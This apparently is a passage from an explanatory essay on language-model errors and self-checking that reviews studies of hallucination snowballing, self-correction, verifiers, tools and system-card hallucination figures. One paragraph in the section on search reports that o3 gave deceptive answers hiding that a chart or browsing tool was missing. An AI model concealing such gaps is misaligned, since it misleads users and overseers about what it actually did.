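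*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 wrongly said 9677 is not a prime number. GPT-4 explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it isn't.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" reports tests of GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and all the numbers were. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether a passenger could get from one city to another, which was never possible. GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as its first token 95.7 per cent of the time, and then explained its answer.

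Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from each wrong explanation and presented it to the same model in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its false claims as false, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. The researchers call it snowballing when an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

These results support the missing-check account better than most, because they come from GPT-4 and match both predictions. GPT-4 had the information needed to reject "13 × 745" but didn't use it while writing the explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model writes whatever is consistent with the "No" it has already written. The same thing may have happened when ChatGPT wrote that it had reviewed a complaint it couldn't open, and then made up an accusation of embezzlement.

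However, the experiment shows only that GPT-4 could catch the invented factors, not its initial wrong answer that 9677 isn't prime. Rejecting 13 as a factor doesn't establish whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 had to decide that in the forward pass that produced its first token, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't reliably test large numbers for primality in one pass. The opening "No" was therefore more like a failure to compute the answer, whereas GPT-4 failed to check the factors it invented afterwards.

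The test design also exaggerates some of the numbers. GPT-4 answered only 16.6 per cent of the questions correctly, fewer than ChatGPT's 39.9 per cent, but every question in a set had the same right answer, so a slight lean towards the wrong answer lowered the score a lot. The 87 per cent figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have rejected true claims. A model that tended to answer "No" to any follow-up question would have scored well, although that can't fully explain GPT-4's results on senators and flights, where its original mistakes were "Yes".

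### A check that runs before the answer is ready

Researchers need to look inside the network to find out why a model misses an error that it has the information to catch. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Validation Gap* for four small open models, none of them a GPT model: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for mathematics, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini.

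Bertolazzi and colleagues generated short solutions to word problems. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution calculates that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. Every sum added two single-digit numbers and came to at least 10. The researchers then put an error into the sum ("5 + 8 = 16"), the conclusion ("Jane has 16 apples") or both, and had models judge whether the reasoning was valid. A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the same solution without the error. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly.

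| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the conclusion only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The last column is surprising because all four models got every one of these sums right when they had to complete it themselves. The mathematics model always added 5 and 8 correctly, yet it almost never flagged a solution that gave 16 twice.

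Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the connections inside each network that affected its verdict and found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of them were enough to reproduce it. The most important parts were attention components in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call "consistency heads". These compare the digits of the sum's result with the digits of the conclusion. The model therefore rejects a solution that gives 13 and then 16, but accepts one that gives the wrong answer, 16, both times. When the researchers copied the activity of six of these heads from a run with mismatched numbers into a run with the repeated error, Qwen became much better at rejecting the error.

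The models work out the right total while reading the faulty solution, but too late to use it in checking the digits. In Qwen, the researchers' probes could read the correct total only from the upper layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have produced for the current and earlier tokens, so the middle layers can't use the total in their comparison.

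The researchers then created the missing route by adding Qwen's layer 22 activity at the first digit of the sum's result to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen's accuracy at catching repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and it remained about as good at catching errors in the sum alone. The same change helped the mathematics model and Phi-3 Mini a great deal, but Llama only modestly.

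This is what the missing-check account predicts, except that these models did check. They tested whether two numbers agreed, not whether the sum was right. Claude's check for familiar names has a similar weakness.

Phi-3 Mini fits the explanation well. It caught more repeated errors than any other model, and the probes could partly read the correct total from its middle layers. The mathematics model fits less well, because it caught the fewest errors even though its middle layers also showed some sign of the total.

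Bertolazzi and colleagues limit their claims to small models and single-digit addition. They also planted the errors, since the models themselves added perfectly. When GPT-4 got five-digit products wrong, probably no layer contained the right answer, so there would have been nothing to send back. The finding is more relevant to errors a model has the skill to avoid, such as GPT-4's wrong factors of 9677.

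### Finding a mistake and correcting it

Self-checking also requires acting on the signal, and models seem better at that than at finding the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, including multi-step arithmetic and sorting words alphabetically. In one solution, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of a list of four words at the fourth step, although its final answer included it. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

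GPT-4 was the best of five models at locating mistakes, but it was right only 52.9 per cent of the time when it judged one step at a time, and 39.8 per cent when it was shown a whole solution at once. GPT-3.5 scored 14.8 and 10.4 per cent respectively. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 never scored above 44 per cent.

Having GPT-4 reason in writing about each step raised its score from 65 to 91 per cent on puzzles about tracking objects that people swap, but lowered it from 68 to 10 per cent on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues found that the more judgments a model made about a solution, the more often it reported mistakes where there were none.

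When researchers gave a model the location of the first mistake and had it continue from there, its results improved on all five kinds of puzzle, and it changed few right answers to wrong ones. They concluded that models can correct errors but can't find them. The comparison somewhat favours correction, because pointing to a mistake also reveals that the answer needs changing. A model would often improve just by replacing the marked step with its next most likely attempt.

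GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its own false claims in Zhang and colleagues' study, but located only half the mistakes in the solutions Tyen and colleagues gave it. Zhang and colleagues had already picked out the claim to question and removed it from its context, which is a large part of the work of checking. Tyen and colleagues' solutions averaged between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the puzzle, and GPT-4 had to work out for itself which step to question. It was also checking another model's work, which might have made the task easier or harder. Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-4 could often judge a possible error when asked about it, but was much worse at finding possible errors itself.

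### Newer models' knowledge of themselves

Some models from 2025 and 2026 report on themselves more accurately. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes research in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could report on its decision processes about as well as people can on theirs. The survey also includes the sceptical view that such reports merely reproduce patterns from the training text, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 seems to have done.

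Models that report their confidence more accurately don't always make better use of it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) collected models' confidence before and after they solved each problem. In most models, accuracy rose with confidence. A model that used this signal would presumably reason for longer when its confidence was low, but no model did so consistently. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, as expected, while several open models wrote more. The signal had little steady influence on how much work the models did, which is close to what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4 in 2023.

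It remains unclear whether the signal reflects what the model itself knows or only features of the question. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting which questions it could answer than which ones the other could. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict its own accuracy may rely on superficial features of the question, so its predictions could fail on unfamiliar material.

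*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this with models that read images as well as text. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to estimate its accuracy on a kind of question after seeing five of its own earlier answers, without being told which were right. An older Qwen model, trained to estimate Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from the same answers, did about as well. So the test found no sign that Qwen3.5-9B had information about its own accuracy beyond what another model could get from its answers. But catching errors doesn't always require such information. A rough estimate of which questions are hard would have been enough to flag GPT-4's products of five-digit numbers, all of which were wrong.

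## What happens when a check is added?

If GPT-4's errors came from a missing check, adding one should remove them. Researchers and developers have tried four remedies, and people often call all of them "checking". The model can write out its steps, as a pupil who added 47 and 38 and got 75 could write down the carry. It can review its answer on request, as the pupil would if the teacher said "look at that again". It can compare its answer with an outside source, as the pupil could with a calculator. Or developers can train it to review answers, as a teacher could spend a term teaching the class to check its work.

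These remedies test different things. A pupil who gets 85 by writing down the carry has used a better method but hasn't checked anything. A term of practice in checking may make the class better at adding as well as checking.

### Writing out the steps

Language models do much better at arithmetic when they write their working first. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Google's models to use a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2, 5 and the carry give 8 with nothing to carry, and finally the answer, 86. The training set had 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned the task with written steps, while even a model with a billion parameters failed to learn it without them. The larger models that used written steps could also solve some sums with nine- and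 ten-digit numbers, longer than any in the training set.

Nye and colleagues saw a second benefit in written steps, besides the extra forward passes. Writing a step down replaces a quantity that can be slightly off inside the network with an exact digit, so small errors are less likely to build up from step to step. Qwen3-4B's carry errors suggest why this could matter. An internal estimate of 1.99 can slip to 2, but once the model has written "carry 1", the next step starts from exactly 1.

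The models still made many errors when they wrote out their steps. Nye and colleagues also had them evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, writing the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total. Writing the steps raised the accuracy of their largest model, which was given four worked examples in the prompt, from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent, and that of a smaller, fine-tuned model from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent. On real computer programs, a model trained on only 374 tasks did worse with written steps (5 per cent) than without them (10 per cent), probably because it had seen too few examples to learn how to write them.

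OpenAI found a similar effect in GPT-3. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps. After fine-tuning, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of them when it wrote a full solution, but 5.2 per cent when it gave only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that very large models could benefit from writing out their steps without fine-tuning. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, beat the best earlier system on GSM8K.

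The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but doesn't validate the step from one to the next, so a wrong carry goes into the next column just as a right one would. The gains from written steps therefore suggest that GPT-3 got many problems wrong because it couldn't finish the calculation in the few forward passes it had, rather than because it didn't check its work.

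### Training a second model to mark solutions

Cobbe and colleagues added a check to a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. They had the model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. In the test, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

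With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. In a summary of the research, OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55 per cent of a sample of the problems and was nearly twice as accurate as fine-tuned GPT-3. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60 per cent of the same sample.

Cobbe and colleagues had already trained all the models to mark their calculations so that a calculator could fill in the results. These gains therefore came mostly from the verifier catching faulty reasoning, such as adding two quantities that should be subtracted.

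The result lends some support to the missing-check account. GPT-3 had often written a correct solution among the hundred, and a network that started out the same could learn to pick it out. But that network was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions, so much of its ability to recognise errors may have come from the training. Verifiers also worked well when they were much smaller than the model whose solutions they checked, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough cues. Results got worse when there were more than 400 solutions to choose from. A larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

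Cobbe and colleagues also wrote that models which produce text token by token have "no mechanism to correct their own errors". GPT-3 did behave that way, but producing text token by token doesn't prevent a model from writing a correction, and later models often correct themselves.

### Calculators and code

From March 2023, OpenAI let GPT-4 use outside programs called plug-ins. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tried two of them on 105 problems they had written. Wolfram Alpha did calculations and looked up scientific data, and Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. Aaronson was at OpenAI at the time, on leave from his university. The table shows the marks GPT-4 earned, including partial credit.

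| Type of problem | Marks available | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, with arbitrary details | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| No calculation needed | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Numerical, of more natural interest | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

GPT-4 earned only about half the marks with either plug-in. On the problems that needed no calculation, random guessing would have earned 22.6 of the 53 marks. Davis and Aaronson were confident that the plug-ins helped, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 without them, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

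A calculator only evaluates the input it is given, so it can't correct a problem that the model has set up wrongly. Using Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored zero on 23 of the 32 problems with arbitrary details. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those failures to a wrong analysis or a misunderstanding of the problem.

GPT-4 also had trouble using the tools. It queried Wolfram Alpha for the date of the Hundred Years' War 40 times without success and then stopped, although it can give the date without a plug-in. In a compound interest problem, it calculated the result year by year itself instead of running a short program, and got the wrong answer. Deciding when to use a calculator requires some ability to judge which answers are likely to be wrong, so a tool doesn't remove the need for self-checking. GPT-4 could sometimes recognise that a plug-in's answer made no physical sense, but it could seldom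 work out what had gone wrong.

A year later, Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. It did far better without plug-ins than GPT-4 had with them, though it still had trouble with problems about space and shape. Better reasoning helps a model set up a calculation but doesn't supply astronomical data, and o1-preview also invented a list of eclipse dates.

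### Asking the model to look again

Asking a model to review its own answer is the cleanest test of whether a missing check explains its errors, because the model gets no outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, and then answer again with that feedback. They allowed up to two rounds of review.

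The researchers used GSM8K; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of right answers. In the rows marked "wrong answers only", the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from reviewing answers that were already right.

| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
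| GPT-3.5, after one review | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, wrong answers only | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, after one review | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, wrong answers only | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

Without the answer key, reviewing never raised a score. Llama 2 did worst, falling from 62 to 36.5 per cent on GSM8K after two reviews. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on Llama 2 and on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and none helped.

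Some of the earlier researchers who reported that review worked had used the answer key to have the model review only its wrong answers. Review then couldn't spoil a right answer. The request for review also revealed that the first answer was wrong, which on a multiple-choice question rules out one option.

When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change its answers, it kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues think the request for a review made the model more likely to choose one of them. They concluded that the models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct, which is consistent with GPT-4's poor record at locating mistakes in PaLM 2's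 solutions.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. To save money, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. Its score on GSM8K fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, a difference of eight problems. We can be fairly confident that reviewing didn't help GPT-4 much, but less confident that it did harm.

Poorly written prompts explain some of the other reported gains. In one writing task with set requirements, answers produced with earlier researchers' prompts scored 53.0 before review and 61.1 after it. The review prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

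Voting on answers worked better than reviewing them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K problem several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7 per cent with one answer to 82.5 with three and 88.2 with nine. They also had three copies of the model criticise each other's answers in a two-round debate, which also took nine responses but reached only 83.0 per cent. Voting relies on disagreement between runs, which semantic entropy also measures. Comparing several of GPT-3.5's answers gave information about its errors that rereading one answer did not.

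### What happens after the word "Wait"

Models may also miss errors because the errors appear in their own replies. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. When the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and then gave the answer as 3, the model explained that the answer is 2. When the same false sentence stood at the start of the model's own reply, the model simply ended the reply there. Tsui measured the difference as

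blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer in 80 cases out of 100 when the error is the user's, but in only 20 when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty steps in long solutions.

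Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The models could evidently correct many of these errors when prompted by a word that often comes before a correction. Tsui traced the problem to post-training. In five common collections of ordinary training examples, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of solutions by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

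Training a model on corrections had a similar effect. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, but most of the test problems were mathematical, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than learning more mathematics.

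Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After a planted error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7 per cent of the time, or 90.2 per cent with "Wait" added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached it 90.8 per cent of the time without the added "Wait".

Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models and found a pattern that differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for errors in the user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it must work mostly in some other way.

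The missing-check account explains planted errors very well, but it is less successful with errors that models made themselves. When Tsui presented the models' own errors as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. A missing check was clearly the problem for the errors they corrected. For the rest, the models may not have known enough to find the error, though they may also have missed some that they could have caught. Every answer in the main tests of "Wait" contained an error, so the results don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as happened with the reviews that Huang and colleagues requested.

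Developers now train this habit of correction directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Mathematics suits this training because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. A model that makes a mistake in its chain of thought, corrects it and reaches the right answer receives the full reward.

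### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics also allows a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows fixed rules. Lean would reject any proof of GPT-3.5's claim that 71786 × 21638 is 1,551,402,068, even though that number is close to the right answer. The check remains reliable however many attempts are made, whereas the GPT-3 verifiers became easier to fool as the number of solutions grew.

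In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. That month, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a Lean proof made with Anthropic's Claude had been announced. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so people have to check that themselves. Once they have, they don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. Formal proof is the strongest kind of outside check, but it can't establish that Brian Hood reported the bribery rather than taking part in it.

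### Why a sum can be redone and a fact cannot

A model can redo a sum from the question alone, but no internal check can lead it to a birthday it never saw in training. If it guesses nine times, with every date equally likely, and a program takes the most common answer, that answer still has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The spread of dates would show that the model is guessing, so a check could lead it to answer "I don't know".

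Many facts fall between these extremes, because the network has stored something relevant but first recalls the wrong answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta designed a remedy for such cases in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The model writes a draft, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions separately, and revises the draft. In their main example, a model asked for politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and it can then remove her from the list.

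Having a 65-billion-parameter Llama model check its draft by answering test questions raised its FActScore on biographies from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent. On list questions, the share of correct items rose from 17 to 36 per cent, mainly because the model removed many more wrong items than right ones. The check worked best when the model answered the test questions without seeing its draft, since it otherwise tended to repeat the draft's errors. Similarly, GPT-4 recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9677 only when asked in a new session.

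Chain-of-verification has the model check its own answers, and its success supports the idea that missing self-checking explains some invented facts. However, almost two-thirds of the items left in the lists after the check were still wrong. If a model has stored nothing about where a person was born, asking it that question separately only gives it another chance to guess.

### Reasoning models and questions about people

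Reasoning training improved mathematics much more reliably than it improved answers about people. PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures. In the April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared them with the older o1:

| PersonQA | Right answers | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. This fits the figures, since right and invented answers add up to 63 per cent for o1 and 92 per cent for o3, so o1 apparently left many more questions unanswered. OpenAI partly attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

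All three are reasoning models, so writing a long chain of thought can't by itself explain the rise. Training that rewards right answers and gives no credit for declining to answer could have made o3 more willing to guess, although OpenAI didn't establish the cause. Being able to correct a sum did not enable the models to hold back doubtful claims about people.

### With and without a search engine

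OpenAI's next models gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA without web access, mostly because they left more questions unanswered. The main GPT-5 reasoning model got 55 per cent of questions right and 40 per cent wrong, compared with 54 and 46 for o3. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model got 26 per cent wrong, compared with 75 for o4-mini.

Biographies allow a comparison with and without search. OpenAI had models write about notable people, and had o3 list the claims in each answer and look them up online. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, two charts from the GPT-5 card, give the share of false claims:

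| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed about three-quarters of each model's errors. The newer model also made far fewer errors than o3 when neither could search. Since it did only slightly better than o3 on SimpleQA, it probably avoided many of these errors by leaving out claims that were likely to be false. An error rate alone doesn't measure how much a biography leaves out.

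OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both incorrect and correct claims for the kinds of requests people send to ChatGPT. In this chart, 12.7 per cent of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5 per cent for the GPT-5 reasoning model. The average number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the newer model hadn't become more accurate just by saying very little. A language model also marked this test. People agreed with it on 75 per cent of the claims they checked, and OpenAI found that its marking was usually more accurate than theirs when they disagreed.

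GPT-5 improved even more when evidence of a problem was available to it. When OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive answer, hiding the fact that it had no chart, in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the GPT-5 reasoning model. With a broken browsing tool, the figures were 61 and 11 per cent. GPT-3.5 had made the same kind of error when it summarised a complaint it couldn't open.

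OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. If a missing check explains the errors, this training should work well, because a model can detect that a chart is missing without knowing anything about the chart. GPT-5 improved less on harder cases. On AbstentionBench, a test that includes vague and unanswerable questions, it abstained on only 53 per cent of the questions where it should have, up from 44 per cent for o3.

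OpenAI changed its main test for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to use conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported one. The improvement was largest at the settings that allow the least reasoning, so longer checking in the chain of thought can't be the whole explanation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, also includes this kind of test. Because OpenAI picks conversations with reported errors, the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use and can't be compared with those for GPT-5.

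In another test in the Astra card, the models got a task that needed a search engine, but none was available. GPT-5.6 Sol was about ten times as likely as Astra to fail to mention this.

### When the model misreads its sources

A model with a search engine no longer has to recall a fact. A program finds relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model answers from that text. This makes a factual question more like an arithmetic problem, because the prompt now contains the information needed for the answer, although the model still has to read it correctly.

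Bing cited Jonathan Turley's own denial as evidence for the accusation against him. Asking for a source would not have exposed this error, because the source existed but contradicted the claim.

Legal research tools have the same weakness. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal documents before answering. The two companies own LexisNexis and Westlaw, the databases in which ChatGPT had claimed to find the invented *Varghese* case. The researchers counted an answer as a "hallucination" if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without a legal database.

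Searching helped, but it also changed the kind of error. The tools sometimes cited a real case for something it didn't decide, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. A lawyer could have discovered that *Varghese* didn't exist by looking it up, but has to read the cases these tools cite to discover the mistake.

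## Is there one cause, or are there several?

Missing self-checking explains some of these errors well, such as the false factor that GPT-4 labelled as false when asked about it separately, but it is a poor explanation for others, such as a wrong birthday for someone absent from the model's training data. Other writers have proposed different single causes for the same errors. Any single cause has to account for wrong sums, invented facts and false claims about people, as well as the many answers that the models get right.

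### Text written without concentrating

In 2019 the writer Sarah Constantin found that the samples OpenAI had published with GPT-2 seemed like ordinary news stories, speeches and school essays when she skimmed them, but made little sense when she concentrated. In a *Lord of the Rings* story, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk in the same sentence. In a speech by a resurrected President Kennedy, scientists rebuild his brain using a sample from his chest.

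Constantin compared GPT-2 to people who aren't concentrating. Such people read and write mostly by relying on which words and ideas tend to go together, so they miss contradictions. Some people she knew could find nothing odd in GPT-2's samples even when they tried. On this view, GPT-2 had learned the effortless part of writing but lacked the attention that catches nonsense. *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, an essay about how people think, calls the missing part a "check for badness" and notes that nothing in GPT-2's training seemed to penalise sloppy thinking.

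Psychologists draw a similar contrast between System 1, fast and intuitive, and System 2, slow and deliberate. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) applied it to GPT-3 in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked GPT-3 a well-known trick question: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? GPT-3 answered 10 cents, as most people do, but the right answer is 5 cents.

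In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The famous wrong answer for the ball's price is 10 cents. When the researchers changed the total to $1.20, GPT-3 answered 20 cents, and for $1.70 it answered 70 cents. It apparently subtracted a dollar each time, so it hadn't just memorised the famous answer. Adding the two prices exposes the mistake in the original problem, because if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. GPT-3 could add numbers of this size, so this is one of the better examples of an error that a check would have caught.

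Nye, Tessler and colleagues then paired GPT-3 with a program that checked its writing. GPT-3 wrote simple stories about people carrying objects between rooms, and the program tracked where everyone was and what they held. If a sentence broke a rule, for example because someone picked up an apple that was in another room, the program rejected it and GPT-3 wrote another. The program rejected 53.1 per cent of GPT-3's sentences, and all 50 stories needed at least one replacement.

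The same program raised GPT-3's score on questions about such stories from 29 to 100 per cent. This is only limited evidence for a missing check, because the program replaced GPT-3's reasoning instead of reviewing it. GPT-3 only translated the stories into simple commands, and the program worked out the answers. Most of the improvement came from the rules that people had written into the program. When the researchers instead used a general-purpose neural network to choose among ten GPT-3 candidates, the score was only 32.5 per cent.

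Slow thinking also combines more time to calculate with a chance to review the result, and these have had different effects. Writing out steps improved GPT-3's arithmetic without any review, while asking GPT-4 to review its answers did not help. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, invented more claims about public figures than the older o1. If a lack of slow thinking caused all three kinds of error, better slow thinking should have reduced them all.

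### The pull of probable text

A different explanation is that the errors arise because the models learned to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argued that a model will favour a likely string of words even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this with rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The method works one letter at a time, so anyone who can decode "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" can also decode "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of unlikely ones.

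McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an answer as

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. For a cipher, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimate of the fit is never perfect, and when it gives wrong answers a first factor above zero, the second factor affects the result.

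In one decoding test, the correct sentence referred to names that people "chanted" for security reasons, but GPT-4 wrote "changed". In a set of such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the more likely wording more often than the correct one. Suppose the coded letters favoured "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" was 20 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence. The combined odds would be 20 to 9 for "changed", a probability of about 69 per cent.

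The same bias toward likely text appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed 97 per cent of word lists correctly when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it wasn't. When counting the words in a list, models did best if the answer was a multiple of ten, since people write 30 far more often than 29. GPT-4 almost always failed on the less common versions of the cipher, and for one of them it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Having GPT-4 write out its steps raised its scores on the ciphers but didn't remove the effect.

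This explains a lot about which wrong answer a model gives. It could account for GPT-3's answer of 99999999, and for ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood was an offender in the bribery scandal he had exposed.

This explanation is less helpful for long multiplication. GPT-3.5's wrong answer to 71786 × 21638 is not a number that people often write. Singh and Strouse also found no strong link between how common a number token was and how accurately GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added.

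McCoy and colleagues' own analysis also needs a second cause. A network falls back on probable text only when it is uncertain what fits, and it might be uncertain because the calculation was too long or because it never learned the fact. Models can't work out a birthday from a name, and their accuracy on birthdays depended heavily on how probable the name was as text. We would expect this if their training data contained more about some people than others.

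### Errors that compound

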